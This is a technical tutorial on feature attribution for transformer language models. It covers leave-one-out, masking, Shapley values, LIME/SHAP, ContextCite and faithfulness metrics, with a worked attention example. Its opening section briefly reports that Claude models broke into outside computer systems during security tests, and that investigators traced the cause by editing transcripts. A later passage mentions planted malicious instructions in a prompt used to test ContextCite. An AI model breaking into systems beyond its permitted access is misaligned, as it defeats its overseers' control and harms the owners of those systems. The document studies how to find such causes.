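# Feature attribution for transformers: finding which inputs drive a prediction

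## What it means to attribute a prediction to its inputs

Feature attribution explains a single output of a machine-learning model by scoring each part of the input for its role in that output. For a language model, this usually means finding which words of the prompt produced the model's answer. For example, given the words "Can you stop the dog from", GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, continues with "barking". An attribution gives each token in the prompt, such as "stop" or "dog", a number called its attribution score. Tokens are the words or pieces of words that a language model reads and writes.

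Attribution matters for AI safety because models sometimes do things their developers did not want, and someone then has to find the cause. In December 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explained why the interpretability team at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, had turned toward research of more immediate use for safety. One reason was a growing need for root-cause investigations of misbehaviour. These often depend on what a model was "thinking" or on "what contextual factors drove its decisions", and the second of these is an attribution question.

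Investigators now often use experiments to find which inputs drove a model's behaviour. After Claude models broke into outside computer systems during security tests, Anthropic edited the transcripts, for instance to make it clearer that the model had access to the real internet, and ran the model again from the edited point. For one of the models, such cues changed what it wrote about its situation more than what it did. Anthropic notes that the method has weaknesses, since an edited transcript does not quite match the original environment and the model may simply continue misbehaviour already in the transcript.

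Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated this kind of inquiry in *Would This Change Your Answer?*. For each odd behaviour, an investigator agent ran 5 to 15 experiments, each time editing the prompt and counting how often the behaviour recurred. One coding error by Google's Gemma model was traced to misleading parameter names in the prompt. They then gave a second agent tools that read a model's internal activations, and asked it to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. It did no better with the tools than with the transcript alone. The tools' output nearly always described both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never connected the two. The tools were not attribution methods, which aim to find that connection. Some attribution methods need only one forward and one backward pass through the model, whereas each edit in this study took 30 new responses,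 but the connections they report may be wrong.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, called the token's embedding. The vector at each position then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds its output to the vector instead of replacing it. This running vector is called the residual stream. Each layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block.

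Attention is the only step that moves information between positions. An attention block contains several heads, and each head applies three learned linear maps to the vectors it receives, which gives every position a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. To compute its output at position $t$, the head compares the query there with the key at each position $s$:

$$e_{ts} = \frac{q_t \cdot k_s}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad a_{ts} = \frac{\exp(e_{ts})}{\sum_r \exp(e_{tr})}, \qquad o_t = \sum_s a_{ts}\, v_s$$

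Here $d$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors. The softmax function in the middle formula turns the raw scores $e_{ts}$, called attention logits, into attention weights $a_{ts}$, which are positive and add up to 1. The head's output at $t$ is an average of the values, with the value at position $s$ weighted by $a_{ts}$. In a model that generates text from left to right, $s$ covers only $t$ and the positions before it. Another linear map carries the heads' outputs back into the residual stream.

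The feed-forward block processes each position separately, applying a linear map, then a nonlinear function to every entry, then a second linear map. Models also normalise the vectors, usually just before each block. LayerNorm, one common method, subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. RMSNorm, another, divides by the root mean square without subtracting the mean. Both then rescale the result by learned factors.

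At the end the model compares the final vector with a stored vector for every token in its vocabulary. In the notation of Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*,

$$\text{logit}_w = x_T^L \cdot U_w$$

where $x_T^L$ is the vector at the last position $T$ after all $L$ layers and $U_w$ is the output vector for token $w$. A logit is thus the raw score of a possible next token, and a softmax over the whole vocabulary turns the logits into probabilities.

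Much of a transformer's computation consists of sums, and a sum is easy to split among its terms. Products and quotients are harder to split when both quantities depend on the input, as when an attention weight multiplies a value or normalisation divides a vector by a number computed from that same vector. The nonlinear function in the feed-forward block is also hard to split. An attribution method has to choose how to handle each of these operations, and much of the disagreement between methods comes from those choices.

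### Choosing the output to explain

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) defines the task formally. A network takes an input $x = [x_1, \dots, x_N]$ and produces several outputs, and the user picks one, $S_c(x)$. An attribution is a list $R^c = [R^c_1, \dots, R^c_N]$ with one entry per input, positive if that input supports the chosen output and negative if it suppresses it. In a transformer, each token enters as a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Many methods therefore score each number and add up the scores for each token.

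The definition requires a single number to explain, but a language model produces tens of thousands of logits at each step. Only differences between logits affect the model's output, so the logit of the chosen token can be misleading on its own. If a word in the prompt raises every logit by 3, for example, no probability changes, but attributing the chosen token's logit still assigns that word a contribution of 3.

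Using the probability as the target removes this problem but creates another. The gradient of a token's probability $p$ with respect to its own logit is $p(1-p)$, which is about 0.01 at $p = 0.99$. A gradient-based method will therefore return tiny scores for the model's most confident predictions. The difference between two logits avoids both problems. A shift common to all logits cancels, and the difference equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities, which does not flatten out as one of them nears 1.

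Explaining the difference between two tokens' scores also answers a more specific question than explaining one score. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) argues that a next-token prediction combines many decisions about part of speech, number, tense and meaning, and that a single set of attribution scores doesn't separate them. When a model completes "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking", a standard gradient method usually gives the highest score to the last word, "from". This helps explain why the next word ends in "-ing", but not why it is "barking". The paper therefore picks a foil, a token that the model could have produced instead, and explains the target's score minus the foil's. With "crying" as the foil, "dog" is evidence for "barking". With "walking" as the foil, the evidence is "stop".

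Many methods need almost no change for this. Write $q(y \mid x)$ for the model's score for token $y$, and $x_{\neg i}$ for the input with token $i$ erased. The contrastive erasure score is

$$S^*_E(x_i) = \big(q(y_t \mid x) - q(y_t \mid x_{\neg i})\big) - \big(q(y_f \mid x) - q(y_f \mid x_{\neg i})\big)$$

with $y_t$ the target and $y_f$ the foil. This is the ordinary erasure score for the target minus the one for the foil.

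Yin and Neubig tested whether contrast helps by using pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, that differ in a single word, such as "Many teenagers were helping themselves" and "Many teenagers were helping herself". For 12 grammatical patterns, they wrote rules to mark the word that determines which version is correct, here "teenagers", and checked how highly each method ranked it in GPT-2 and a similar open model, GPT-Neo. Contrastive scores identified the marked words better overall, while ordinary scores did not always beat random numbers. The advantage tended to grow with the distance between the marked word and the prediction. In a user study, contrastive explanations also made people better at guessing which of two words GPT-2 had given the higher probability.

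The grammar test scores a method by whether it picks out the words a linguist would, but a model may choose the right verb form in some other way. A good score therefore doesn't prove faithfulness, the degree to which an attribution reflects what the model does. The case for contrastive targets rests at least as much on the arithmetic of logits as on this test. Later comparisons of methods still use contrastive targets. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) ran contrastive versions of several methods on the small GPT-2 model, and Arras and colleagues explain the gap between the logits of a singular and a plural verb.

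### Sensitivity and contribution

With the target fixed, "how much did this token matter?" still has two meanings. Sensitivity is how far the output would move if the token changed slightly, and contribution is how much of the model's actual output is due to the token.

Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference between sensitivity and contribution with a linear model that predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments, $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$. The sensitivities are the slopes, 1.05 and 10, so the model is almost ten times as sensitive to the second investment. If the person puts 10,000 into the first investment and 100 into the second, they contribute 10,500 and 1,000 to the final capital, so the first accounts for over nine-tenths of the total. Sensitivity is useful for deciding where to invest more money, while contribution explains how much of the final capital came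 from each investment.

*Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), a study of neural networks in geoscience, points out that sensitivity is measured in units of output per unit of input, while contribution is measured in units of output. An input can also contribute to the output when the sensitivity to it is zero. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) describes a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input grows and then goes flat. On the flat part, the slope is zero even though the input is the only reason the output is 1.

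Sensitivity is still the right measure of how fragile a prediction is. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) applies it to the Lorenz-63 system, a simple chaotic model whose path winds around two lobes. Sensitivity is low while the path stays on one lobe and peaks in the region between them, where a small nudge can send the path to the other lobe.

Papers use the word "saliency" differently, though. That study uses it for the plain gradient, which measures sensitivity. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) uses it for the effect of each word on the prediction and contrasts this with sensitivity. A method's formula is therefore a safer guide than its name to what it measures.

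Contributions invite a check that sensitivities do not: they ought to add up. This property is conservation, also called completeness. With $f(x)$ for the output, $\phi_i$ for the score of input $i$, and $x'$ for a baseline, a reference input that stands for the features being absent, it reads

$$\sum_i \phi_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

If the baseline gives an output of zero, the scores add up to the output itself. Some methods are stricter and keep the total score the same at every layer from the output back to the input, except for what the model's bias terms absorb. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) reserves the word "attribution" for methods that satisfy completeness, but most writers also use it for plain gradients.

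Conservation is a weak guarantee, since a method that assigns the whole output to the first token of every prompt would satisfy it. Reasonable attributions can also satisfy it and still disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) takes the product $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the point (1, 1), where the output is 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), a standard gradient method gives each input a score of ½. With a baseline of (1, 0), the same method gives 0 to the first input and 1 to the second. Both sets of scores add up to the change from the baseline, and both are correct. They differ because they compare the input with different baselines. Every attention head in a transformer contains products of this kind, because it multiplies attention weights by values.

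### Three tokens and one attention head

A small example shows the problem. One attention head reads three tokens, A, B and C. Each value is a single number to keep the arithmetic short, and the head's output is the quantity to explain.

| Token | Attention logit | Exponential of the logit | Attention weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.916 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 4 |
| B | 0.405 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 1 |
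| C | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | −2 |

The exponentials add up to 5, and dividing each by 5 gives the weights. The output is

$$0.5 \times 4 + 0.3 \times 1 + 0.2 \times (-2) = 2.0 + 0.3 - 0.4 = 1.9$$

Which token is responsible for the 1.9 depends on whether a token should get credit only for the value it supplies or also for its effect on the weights. A seems the natural answer because it has the largest weight and the largest value, though its term alone is more than the whole output. C has a negative term, and it also takes up a fifth of the attention, which A and B would otherwise share. B's term is positive, so it seems to raise the output. But the output is a weighted average, and B's value of 1 is below that average, so B also seems to lower it.

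Four families of methods attribute a prediction to its inputs. Removal methods measure how the output changes when inputs are removed, either one at a time for a leave-one-out score or in many combinations for a Shapley value. Gradient methods compute the slope of the output with respect to each input and often multiply it by the input. Attention tracing follows attention weights across layers to estimate how much of each token reaches the final position. Relevance propagation passes the output score backward through the network, splitting it at each layer according to a fixed rule, until all of it is assigned to the input tokens.

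## Removing inputs and measuring the change

The most direct way to find out what an input does is to take it out, run the model again and see how far the output moves. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, define the leave-one-out score of input $i$ as

$$\text{LOO}_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})$$

where $x_{\setminus i}$ is the input without $i$. The formula uses only the model's outputs, so two networks that compute the same function always get the same scores. Some cheaper methods lack this property, implementation invariance, and researchers often judge them by how closely they match leave-one-out.

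Leave-one-out scores don't necessarily add up to the output. You et al. give the example of multiplying three inputs, 2, 3 and 4, to get 24. Setting any one of them to zero makes the product zero, so each input scores 24 and the scores total 72. Each score correctly measures the effect of removing one input, but it can't be read as that input's share of the output.

### Ways to remove a token

A transformer has no built-in way to mark a word as absent, so the tester has to choose how to represent its absence. The simplest option is to delete the token, but this shifts later tokens one position earlier and may change the meaning of the remaining words. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a passage that places John in Boston and Charlie in New York, then adds that "he" sometimes visits San Francisco. Deleting the sentence about Charlie makes "he" refer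 to John. Deleting a single word can be worse, because it often leaves an unnatural sentence.

Masking leaves the text in place but blocks attention to the token in every head and layer. The softmax then spreads the attention over the tokens that remain:

$$o_t^{\setminus i} = \frac{\sum_{s \neq i} \exp(e_{ts})\, v_s}{\sum_{s \neq i} \exp(e_{ts})}$$

*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) shows that masking a token is the same as deleting it while every other token keeps its old position. Masking therefore produces the same broken sentences as deletion, and it also leaves a gap in the position numbers that ordinary text never has.

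The three tokens of the example have exponentials of 2.5, 1.5 and 1 and values of 4, 1 and −2, and the head's output is 1.9. With A masked, the output is (1.5 × 1 + 1 × (−2)) / 2.5 = −0.2, so A scores 1.9 − (−0.2) = 2.1. With B masked, the output rises to 8 / 3.5 = 2.29, and B scores −0.39. With C masked, it rises to 11.5 / 4 = 2.875, and C scores −0.98. For a single head, all three scores follow from one formula:

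$$\text{LOO}_i = \frac{a_i}{1 - a_i}\,(v_i - o)$$

The sign depends only on whether the token's value is above or below the head's output.

*Value Zeroing*, a method from *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023), removes only the token's value vector, setting it to zero in every head of a layer and leaving the queries, keys and attention weights unchanged. The argument for this is that removing a token from a layer's input also shifts attention among the other tokens, which mixes two effects. In the example, zeroing a token removes only its own term from the sum, so the scores are 2.0, 0.3 and −0.4.

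B's score changes sign because the two methods treat its 30% of the attention differently. Masking redistributes that share to A and C, whose weighted average is 2.29. B's value is only 1, so the output rises when B is masked. Zeroing B's value leaves the attention weights unchanged and replaces the 1 with 0, so the output falls. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, use the term dynamic routing for attention that the model recomputes after a change and fixed routing for attention held at its original weights. Dynamic routing shows what the model would do without the word, while fixed routing shows how much the word's content contributed to this particular output.

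Zeroing a value has its own drawbacks. The head still assigns 30% of its attention to B, but B contributes nothing to the head's output, a state that real text is unlikely to produce. The method also depends on the network's internals, so it lacks implementation invariance. The published version scores a token by the cosine distance between a layer's output vectors with and without that token's value. This distance has no sign, so it would not show that C lowers the output.

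*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* tested Value Zeroing on BERT, an early language model from Google that fills in blanks. The test used sentences like those in Yin and Neubig's grammar test, each with one cue word that determines the correct form of another word. Value Zeroing gave the cue words more weight than rival methods did, while raw attention weights did worse than random scores. BERT chose the right form 96% of the time, so it must have used information from the cue word. However, that information can travel through other tokens, so the test cannot show how much each layer should take from the cue directly.

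A third option is to set the token's embedding to zero at the start. If the key and value maps have no bias terms, the token then has a value of 0 and an attention logit of 0. A logit of 0 still gives a positive attention weight, so in the example a zeroed A receives 1 / 3.5, or 29%, of the attention. The model also receives a vector that doesn't belong to any word in its vocabulary.

| Method | What stays fixed | A | B | C | Total |
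|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask the token | Positions of the other tokens | 2.10 | −0.39 | −0.98 | 0.74 |
| Zero its embedding | Positions and number of tokens | 2.04 | 0.12 | −0.40 | 1.77 |
| Zero its value | All attention weights | 2.00 | 0.30 | −0.40 | 1.90 |

The last row adds up to the output only because the example is a single head. In a full model, nonlinear layers follow the head, so the row no longer adds up to the output.

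*ReAGent* (Zhao and Shan, 2024) replaces tokens with other words instead of blanks or zeros. At each step, it picks 30% of the prompt's tokens at random and swaps in words predicted by RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. If the probability of the target token then falls by 0.5, from 0.8 to 0.3, the method adds log(1.5 / 0.5) = 1.10 to the running score of every replaced token and subtracts 1.10 from the rest. It stops when it can replace the lowest-scoring 70% of the tokens and still find the target among the model's top three predictions. A softmax turns the running scores into positive numbers, so ReAGent, like Value Zeroing, can't show that a token works against the output.

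Replacement keeps the text fairly natural, but the score depends on the new word. If A were replaced by a token with the same attention logit and a value of 3, the output would fall only to 1.4, and A would score 0.5 instead of about 2. When the surrounding words make the missing word easy to predict, RoBERTa may fill in the original word, which leaves the input unchanged. Sarpong and Commey distinguish between filling a gap without regard to the rest of the input and filling it with what is likely given the rest. The two methods agree only when the features are independent, and words in a sentence are not independent.

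Zhao and Shan's tests suggest that plausible words help more with speed than with accuracy. With RoBERTa's words, the method stopped after an average of 108 to 364 steps, depending on the model, compared with 3,126 to 4,878 with random words. Random words did better on one of the two faithfulness measures for all six models, and results on the other were mixed. Even the faster version takes more computation than leave-one-out. The prompts averaged 35 to 50 tokens, so leave-one-out could cover one in about 50 runs.

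### Shapley values

Leave-one-out tests each token only against the full prompt. The Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the gains of a group among its members, tests it against every possible subset of the others. Write $v(S)$ for the model's output when only the tokens in $S$ are present, and $n$ for the number of tokens. The Shapley value of token $i$ is

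$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{r=1}^{n!} \Big[\,v\big(B_r \cup \{i\}\big) - v\big(B_r\big)\Big]$$

The sum runs over the $n!$ possible orders of the tokens, and $B_r$ is the set of tokens that come before $i$ in order $r$. So $\phi_i$ is the average change from adding token $i$ to the tokens that come before it.

The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four axioms: efficiency, symmetry, null and additivity. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) applies them to the source documents of a summary. Efficiency is another name for completeness. Symmetry gives equal scores to inputs that contribute equally to every subset, and the null axiom gives zero to an input that never changes the output. Additivity requires the scores for a sum of two outputs to be the sums of the scores for each. This is useful for contrastive targets because the Shapley values for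 the difference between two logits are the differences between the two sets of values.

With masking as the way to remove tokens, the example gives these outputs:

| Tokens present | None | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0 | 4 | 1 | −2 | 2.875 | 2.286 | −0.2 | 1.9 |

Three tokens can be added in six orders. B comes first in two of them and raises the output by 1 each time. It changes the output by −1.125 when added after A alone and by 1.8 when added after C alone. In the other two orders it comes last and changes the output by −0.386. Its average change over the six orders is 0.32. The same calculation gives 3.06 for A and −1.48 for C, and the three scores add up to 1.9.

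The value of 0 for an empty set is a convention, because a softmax over no tokens is undefined. One could also argue for 1, the plain average of the three values. Every score would then fall by 1/3 (about 0.33), and B's would become −0.02. The sign of B's score therefore depends on which convention is used.

### When either of two tokens is enough

Suppose a prompt states a fact twice, and the model's output is 1 if at least one copy is present and 0 if neither is. Removing either copy alone leaves the output at 1, so leave-one-out gives both copies a score of zero. The Shapley calculation adds the copies one at a time and averages over both orders. Whichever copy is added first contributes the full 1, so each gets ½. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that leave-one-out fails in the same way for teams of agents where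 every agent has a clone.

Researchers disagree on whether the ½ is a good answer. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) applies the same two-player game to a pair of identical models and treats the result as a failure, because either model could be removed without any loss. *Fair Document Valuation* treats splitting the credit as an advantage, since it rewards writers for adding something new. The better choice depends on the use. Someone trimming a prompt one sentence at a time needs to know whether a sentence is dispensable, and leave-one-out shows that. But leave-one-out badly misleads someone looking for the cause of an answer, because it gives both inputs a score of zero.

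Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out that a sentence which fully supports an answer will score low if the model would have given the same answer from its own knowledge. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) builds on this with a rule for telling whether an answer came from the passages or the model's knowledge. The rule divides each positive leave-one-out score by the total of the positive scores. With $k$ passages, it credits a passage if its share is at least $1/k$, and otherwise credits the model's knowledge.

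Relative shares are a weak basis for deciding whether a response came from a passage or from the model's own knowledge. Suppose removing one of two passages lowers the log-probability of the response by 6 and removing the other lowers it by 4. The second passage has a share of 40%, so under a rule that requires half, the response is attributed to the model's knowledge instead of that passage. Yet the response is about 55 times less likely without it. If two passages state the same fact, both can score zero, and the response will again be attributed to the model's knowledge.

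### Sampling, LIME and SHAP

Calculating exact Shapley values requires the model's output for every subset of the inputs. Ten documents have 1,024 subsets, while 1,000 tokens have about $10^{301}$. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026), which scores the documents that a model retrieves to answer a question, notes that exact calculation is feasible only for small numbers of documents. *TokenShapley* (2025) points out that the structure of nearest-neighbour models allows a much faster exact calculation.

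Shapley values are usually estimated by averaging over random orders of the tokens. With 1,000 tokens, each order takes about 1,000 forward passes, so 100 orders take about 100,000, compared with 1,001 for leave-one-out. Halving the error in a token's score takes four times as many orders. In experiments on choosing which passages to keep in a prompt, *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) found leave-one-out reasonable on a small budget but less accurate and less robust than Shapley values.

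LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) removes random sets of features from an input, records the model's output each time, and fits a linear function that predicts the output from which features were present. The function's coefficients are the attribution scores. The fit gives more weight to samples close to the original input, but the choice of weights is heuristic.

SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, replaces that rule of thumb with a derived one. Its Kernel SHAP version weights a sample that keeps the set $S$ by

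$$\pi(S) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

With these weights and enough samples, the coefficients of the linear fit are the Shapley values. The weight is infinite for the empty and the full set, which forces the fit to match the real output at both ends. With 1,000 tokens, the subsets that keep a single token have 250 times as much total weight as those that keep 500. Kernel SHAP therefore relies heavily on nearly empty and nearly full prompts, and a language model is least likely to behave as it does on the original text when the prompt is nearly empty.

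### Cutting the cost for long prompts

The easiest way to reduce computation is to score sentences instead of tokens. ContextCite does this by fitting a linear function, like LIME, but it weights all samples equally. Each sample drops each sentence with probability ½. ContextCite assumes that only a few sentences matter, so its fit pushes most coefficients to zero. Under this assumption, the number of samples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of sentences. In one case, 32 samples were enough for a text of 98 sentences.

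Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on question answering and news summaries with two small open models. With 32 samples, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, attention and gradient scores. It also beat Kernel SHAP at finding the sentences whose removal most reduced the probability of the response. When they planted malicious instructions in the context, ContextCite ranked them as the top influence more than 95% of the time. Its predictions were less accurate for single words, which depend on one another more than sentences do.

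Duplicated facts are a problem here too. If five sentences state the same fact and any one is enough, an ordinary linear fit to such samples gives each a coefficient of 1/16, because a sentence matters only when the other four are missing. The Shapley value of each is 1/5. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest holding back a few samples to check whether the linear fit predicts them, which would expose this failure.

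*AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) uses three shortcuts to estimate leave-one-out scores faster. First, it reuses the model's stored keys and values for the text before the removed sentence, which the removal doesn't change. In theory this halves the work. Second, it scores whole paragraphs, then scores sentences only in the highest-scoring few. Third, it uses a smaller model from the same family in place of the large one. Scores from Llama models with 8 billion and 1 billion parameters had correlations of 0.94 and 0.88 with those from the 70-billion-parameter model. Together, these shortcuts made attribution more than 300 times faster.

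The paragraph step relies on a paragraph's score being close to the sum of its sentences' scores. The two had a correlation of 0.97 on questions that each draw on more than one paragraph. But the method would fail if a fact appeared in two paragraphs, because removing either one alone would have no effect and the first round could therefore discard both.

Another approach does most of the computation in advance. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) introduces AT2, which uses the model's attention weights to predict the effect of removing text. It learns how much each attention head should count from 2,000 examples with 32 random removals each, or about 64,000 forward passes. After that, each attribution takes less than half the time of one forward pass. AT2 therefore uses less computation overall than a method that runs 32 passes per response once there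 are more than about 2,000 responses to attribute. It performed about as well as fitting a separate linear function to each response.

*Jevidence* (2026) adapts the idea to models that choose among options without writing a response, and trains on leave-one-out scores instead of random removals. This probably makes the method miss duplicates again, because when either of two passages is enough for the prediction, both have leave-one-out scores of zero.

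For a prompt of 1,000 tokens in 50 sentences and 10 paragraphs, the costs compare as follows:

| Method | Forward passes |
|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values for tokens | about $10^{301}$ |
| Shapley values from 100 random orders of the tokens | about 100,000 |
| Leave-one-out for tokens | 1,001 |
| Leave-one-out for sentences | 51 |
| Leave-one-out for paragraphs, then for the sentences of the best two | 22, half of them on a shorter text |
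| ContextCite with 32 samples | 32 |
| AT2 | under half the time of one pass, after about 64,000 in training |

None of these shortcuts is guaranteed to be accurate for a real language model. Liaw and colleagues prove such a guarantee for their method, under an assumption. They give each token a variable $w$ that runs from 0 (present) to 1 (masked), and multiply the token's exponential in the softmax by $1-w$. The output then changes smoothly with $w$, so they can write the effect of a removal as a Taylor series around the full prompt. One backward pass gives the first term for every token. For the later terms, they change all the $w$ values together in random directions and average the results.

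In the example, the series for A is 1.05 + 0.525 + 0.26 + …, which adds up to the leave-one-out score of 2.1. Each term is the previous term multiplied by A's attention weight of 0.5. The first term gives half of the effect, and the first four add up to 1.97. For a token with 5% of the attention, the first term alone gives 95% of the effect.

If the later terms shrink fast enough, a condition that Liaw and colleagues call stability, the number of runs needed depends on the required accuracy, not the length of the prompt. Halving the error roughly doubles the number of runs. Liaw and colleagues prove that no method with the same kind of access to the model can reduce the number of runs by more than a constant factor.

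There is little evidence so far that real models are stable. Liaw and colleagues tested a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on a prompt of 12 passages, one of which contained the answer. They scored that passage by direct removal, and for the other 11 the terms shrank over the four orders they measured. They acknowledge that plain leave-one-out may be faster for so few passages. The method would be more useful on prompts with thousands of passages, but nobody has yet checked whether models are stable on them.

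## Testing whether an attribution is faithful

Attribution methods often disagree about the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations was below 0.5. Choosing among methods requires a better test than checking whether the highlighted words look sensible.

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven text datasets, distinguishes plausible explanations from faithful ones. An explanation is plausible if it picks out the words that people marked as evidence, and faithful if it picks out the words the model relied on. Suppose a classifier calls a film review negative because of the director's name. Highlighting the name is faithful, even though it looks odd. Highlighting the word "dull" instead would be plausible but unfaithful. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer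 and colleagues, 2018) found that some attribution maps for images closely resemble the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use the model at all.

### Deletion and insertion curves

Most tests of faithfulness remove inputs in the order of their scores and track the output. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, set out the procedure for images. It starts from the full input $x^{(0)}$, and step $k$ destroys the information in the $k$-th most relevant region. This order is called MoRF, for "most relevant first". The score is the area over the resulting curve:

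$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f\big(x^{(0)}\big) - f\big(x^{(k)}_{\text{MoRF}}\big) \right\rangle$$

Here $L$ is the number of steps and the angle brackets denote an average over the dataset. A larger area means the output fell sooner. Samek and colleagues replaced 100 small squares, about 16% of each image, with random pixels, and compared each method's order with a random one. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) had the largest area on all three datasets. Plain gradients did worse than the random order on one of them.

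LeRF removes the least relevant inputs first, so a good attribution keeps the output high for as long as possible. The area between the two curves combines both tests:

$$\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L} \Big( f\big(x^{(k)}_{\text{LeRF}}\big) - f\big(x^{(k)}_{\text{MoRF}}\big) \Big)$$

An insertion test starts from an empty input and adds tokens, most relevant first. Inserting the top five tokens gives the same text as deleting all the others, so the insertion curve is the LeRF curve read backward if both tests represent missing tokens the same way.

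Comprehensiveness and sufficiency each use a single point on these curves. If $s$ is the probability of the predicted class and $R$ is the set of top-scored tokens, then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x_{\setminus R}), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(x_R)$$

where $x_{\setminus R}$ is the text without those tokens and $x_R$ is those tokens alone. Comprehensiveness should be high, because removing the evidence should hurt the prediction. Sufficiency should be low, because the evidence alone should support it. Work on graph networks uses similar measures under the name fidelity.

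These formulas assume a positive output. A difference between two logits can be negative, in which case removing the inputs responsible for it raises the output toward zero. *From Clever Hans to Hypotheses* (2026), which explains a transformer for brain recordings, therefore removes the most negative channels first when the output is negative.

### Rankings ignore size and sign

A deletion test uses only the order of the scores. In the three-token example, the attention weights for A, B and C are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the leave-one-out scores are 2.10, −0.39 and −0.98, and the Shapley values are 3.06, 0.32 and −1.48. B's score is negative under leave-one-out but positive under the other two methods, and the attention weights give C a positive score although C lowers the output. But all three methods rank A first, B second and C last. Masking A and then B therefore takes the output from 1.9 to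 −0.2 and then to −2 for each method, and the area over the curve for these two removals is always (0 + 2.1 + 3.9) / 3 = 2.0.

Ranking the leave-one-out scores by absolute size would put C before B. The successive outputs would then be 1.9, −0.2 and 1, and the area would fall to 1.0. A published deletion score is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper states whether it ranked inputs by signed or absolute scores.

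Infidelity is a measure that does use the size of the scores. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, give it as

$$\text{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(\phi^\top I - [\,s(x) - s(x - I)\,]\big)^2\Big]$$

where $\phi$ is the list of scores and $I$ is a random change to the input. The scores predict how far the output will fall, and infidelity is the mean squared error of that prediction. With masking, the predicted fall is the sum of the masked tokens' scores. In the example, masking A and B together lowers the output by 3.9. The Shapley values predict 3.38, leave-one-out predicts 1.71 and the attention weights predict 0.8.

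| Scores | Area over the deletion curve | Squared error, one token masked | Squared error, two tokens masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 2.0 | 1.47 | 5.47 |
| Leave-one-out | 2.0 | 0 | 1.79 |
| Shapley values | 2.0 | 0.56 | 0.54 |

This comparison puts attention weights at a disadvantage because they aren't in units of the output, though no positive rescaling would give C the right sign. Leave-one-out has no error when one token is masked, because its scores are defined as the effect of masking one token, but Shapley values are more accurate when two are masked. So even in a test that uses the size of the scores, the best method depends on which changes to the input we decide matter.

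### Measures that contradict each other

Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of infidelity, comprehensiveness and sufficiency can rank the same two explanations in opposite order. This can happen in ordinary text. Suppose a classifier's probability starts at 0.1, rises by 0.6 if the text states a certain fact at least once, and rises by 0.2 if it contains the word "clearly". A text with two copies of the fact and the word "clearly" scores 0.9. If an explanation may name only one item, naming one copy of the fact gives a sufficiency of 0.2 and a comprehensiveness of 0, because the other copy remains when that one is removed. Naming "clearly" gives a sufficiency of 0.6 and a comprehensiveness of 0.2. Lower is better for sufficiency and higher is better for comprehensiveness, so the two metrics rank these explanations in opposite order.

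Other measures conflict too. One is the fraction of top-scored tokens that must be removed before the model changes its decision, where a smaller fraction is better. According to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), the explanations that do best on this measure may do worst on sufficiency.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement, which an evaluator must complete by choosing which inputs to compare, what counts as a good response and how to combine the results. In their view, the use of the explanation should justify those choices. Their example is the notice that US lenders must send when they refuse credit, which has to list the principal reasons. The form of such a notice settles only some of the choices. Their view seems right for the example above, because an applicant who wants to know what to fix needs reasons whose removal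 would change the decision, which is closer to comprehensiveness.

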